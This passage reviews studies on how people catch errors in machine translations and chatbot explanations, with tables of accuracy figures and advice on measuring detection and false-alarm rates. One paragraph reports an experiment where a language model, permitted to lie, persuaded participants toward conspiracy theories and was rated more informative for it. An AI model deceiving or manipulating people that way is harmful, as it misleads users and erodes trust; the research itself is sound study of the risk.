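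Participants caught more errors with highlights, and they were about as likely to be right when they marked a translation as having a major error (91% with highlights, 90% without). Even with highlights, they missed or underrated more than a quarter of the errors that reversed the meaning. Some noticed many false alarms among the highlights and worried that they might overlook errors in the unmarked text. Highlights can help a bilingual reviewer decide where to look first, but the reviewer should still read the rest.

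### How people notice errors in translated chat

People in a conversation often see no reason to check a translation. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, recorded 19 role-played chats that Google Translate translated between English and Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. The pairs played roles such as a landlord and tenant, or a parent interviewing a nanny. Afterwards, the researchers showed them the original messages.

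Participants judged a translation by whether it was fluent and fitted the conversation. One parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies. The Igbo translation made the nanny think the child was stubborn, and the nanny replied, "I can handle them". The parent took this as an answer about the allergy. Each message made sense to its reader, so neither noticed the misunderstanding.

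Even when people noticed a problem, they often didn't try to solve it. By the researchers' rough count, participants ignored the confusing part of a message 60 times, guessed its meaning 21 times and asked for clarification 20 times. They replied in general terms, which gave the other person the impression that the message had been clear. Some blamed their partner for the system's errors. For example, a tenant's polite question about when someone could fix the ceiling reached the landlord as "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling", and the landlord thought the tenant was being pushy.

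An aid that appears only on request would not have helped with the allergy, because nobody would have asked for it. Robertson and Díaz suggest automatic warnings that focus on fluent but wrong translations and on changes in tone. Such warnings would have to be rare enough that people don't learn to ignore them.

### When a chatbot explains a wrong answer

Chatbot users can usually read the whole reply but may not know whether it is true. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true. Some saw only the claims, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some were given an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

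| Help | All claims | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | not reported here |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People were about as accurate overall with explanations as with the passages, and took less than half the time. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people with no help, and worse than guessing. If these accuracy rates held for other systems, explanations would give higher accuracy than passages only when the system judged more than 70% of the claims correctly. Current systems are far better than GPT-3.5, which makes wrong explanations rarer but not necessarily easier to detect.

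Si and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. People who saw both arguments over-relied less on wrong explanations, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw the passages. Adding the ordinary explanation to the passages did not help people more than the passages alone.

In this experiment, the explanation always came with a verdict, so the verdict alone may have misled people. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. The researchers counted any details that supported the answer as an explanation, whether or not those details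 reflected how a model reached it.

Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Links also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both made people more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions. A convincing explanation can therefore make people less likely to reject a wrong answer than if they had seen the answer alone.

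People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This finding rests on only three explanations. Their contradictions arose naturally, so those answers may have differed from the others in other ways. Readers can also use this cue only if the system contradicts itself and they notice.

The translation experiment by Ki and colleagues did not show the same harm. People who saw explanations switched from rejecting a bad translation to accepting it 17 times, compared with 16 for back-translations, 16 for highlights and 12 for tables. The results may differ because Theta's explanations supported its own answers, while Llama's assessed a translation and could criticise it.

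People can also prefer a chatbot that misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could change people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more when it argued for the conspiracy. A later correction could reverse the effect on their beliefs.

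The study shows that people can rate false content as more informative than true content. However, these models' replies were meant to persuade, so the results do not show how often an ordinary mistaken reply would mislead people.

### What a deployer should measure

Anyone who adds an aid to a translation or dialogue system should test it with known good and bad outputs and calculate two rates:

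detection rate = bad outputs rejected / all bad outputs

false alarm rate = good outputs rejected / all good outputs

A single accuracy figure depends on the mix of outputs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 translations are bad and people decide as they did with the aids tested by Ki and colleagues:

| Aid | Bad translations stopped, of 50 | Good translations held back, of 950 | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
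| None, and everything is shared | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Question-and-answer table | 35 | 143 | 84% |
| Back-translation | 31 | 179 | 80% |
| Written explanation | 34 | 296 | 69% |
| Error highlights | 27 | 240 | 74% |

Sharing every translation without review gives the highest accuracy but stops no errors. People stop almost the same number of bad translations with tables as with explanations, but with explanations they send twice as many good ones for unnecessary review. People might behave differently if bad translations were this rare, so the final test should use a realistic mix of good and bad translations. The deployer can then weigh the cost of a review against the harm of a missed error.

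Measuring the detection rate on a realistic mix of good and bad outputs takes many judgments. If the rate is about 70%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 independent judgments of bad outputs. If 5% of outputs are bad, people would have to judge about 6,400 outputs to reach that number. It takes fewer judgments to measure detection first on a set with many bad outputs, and then check on a smaller realistic set whether people become less watchful.

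The deployer should count serious errors separately. Otherwise, the hospital study would have favoured quality estimates, even though they let through more of the dangerous translations. The deployer should also measure accuracy separately for cases where the aid was right and where it was wrong. In the study by Si and colleagues, accuracy was 74% overall but 35% when the explanation was wrong. A comparison group that reconsiders its decisions without an aid would show how much of any gain comes from a second look.

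Satisfaction ratings cannot replace these measurements. Participants in the study by Ki and colleagues rated tables, back-translations and explanations equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, although their decisions differed. The physicians were more confident about using the quality estimator in their work (2.6 out of 5) than Google Translate with back-translation (1.6), although back-translations revealed more of the dangerous errors.
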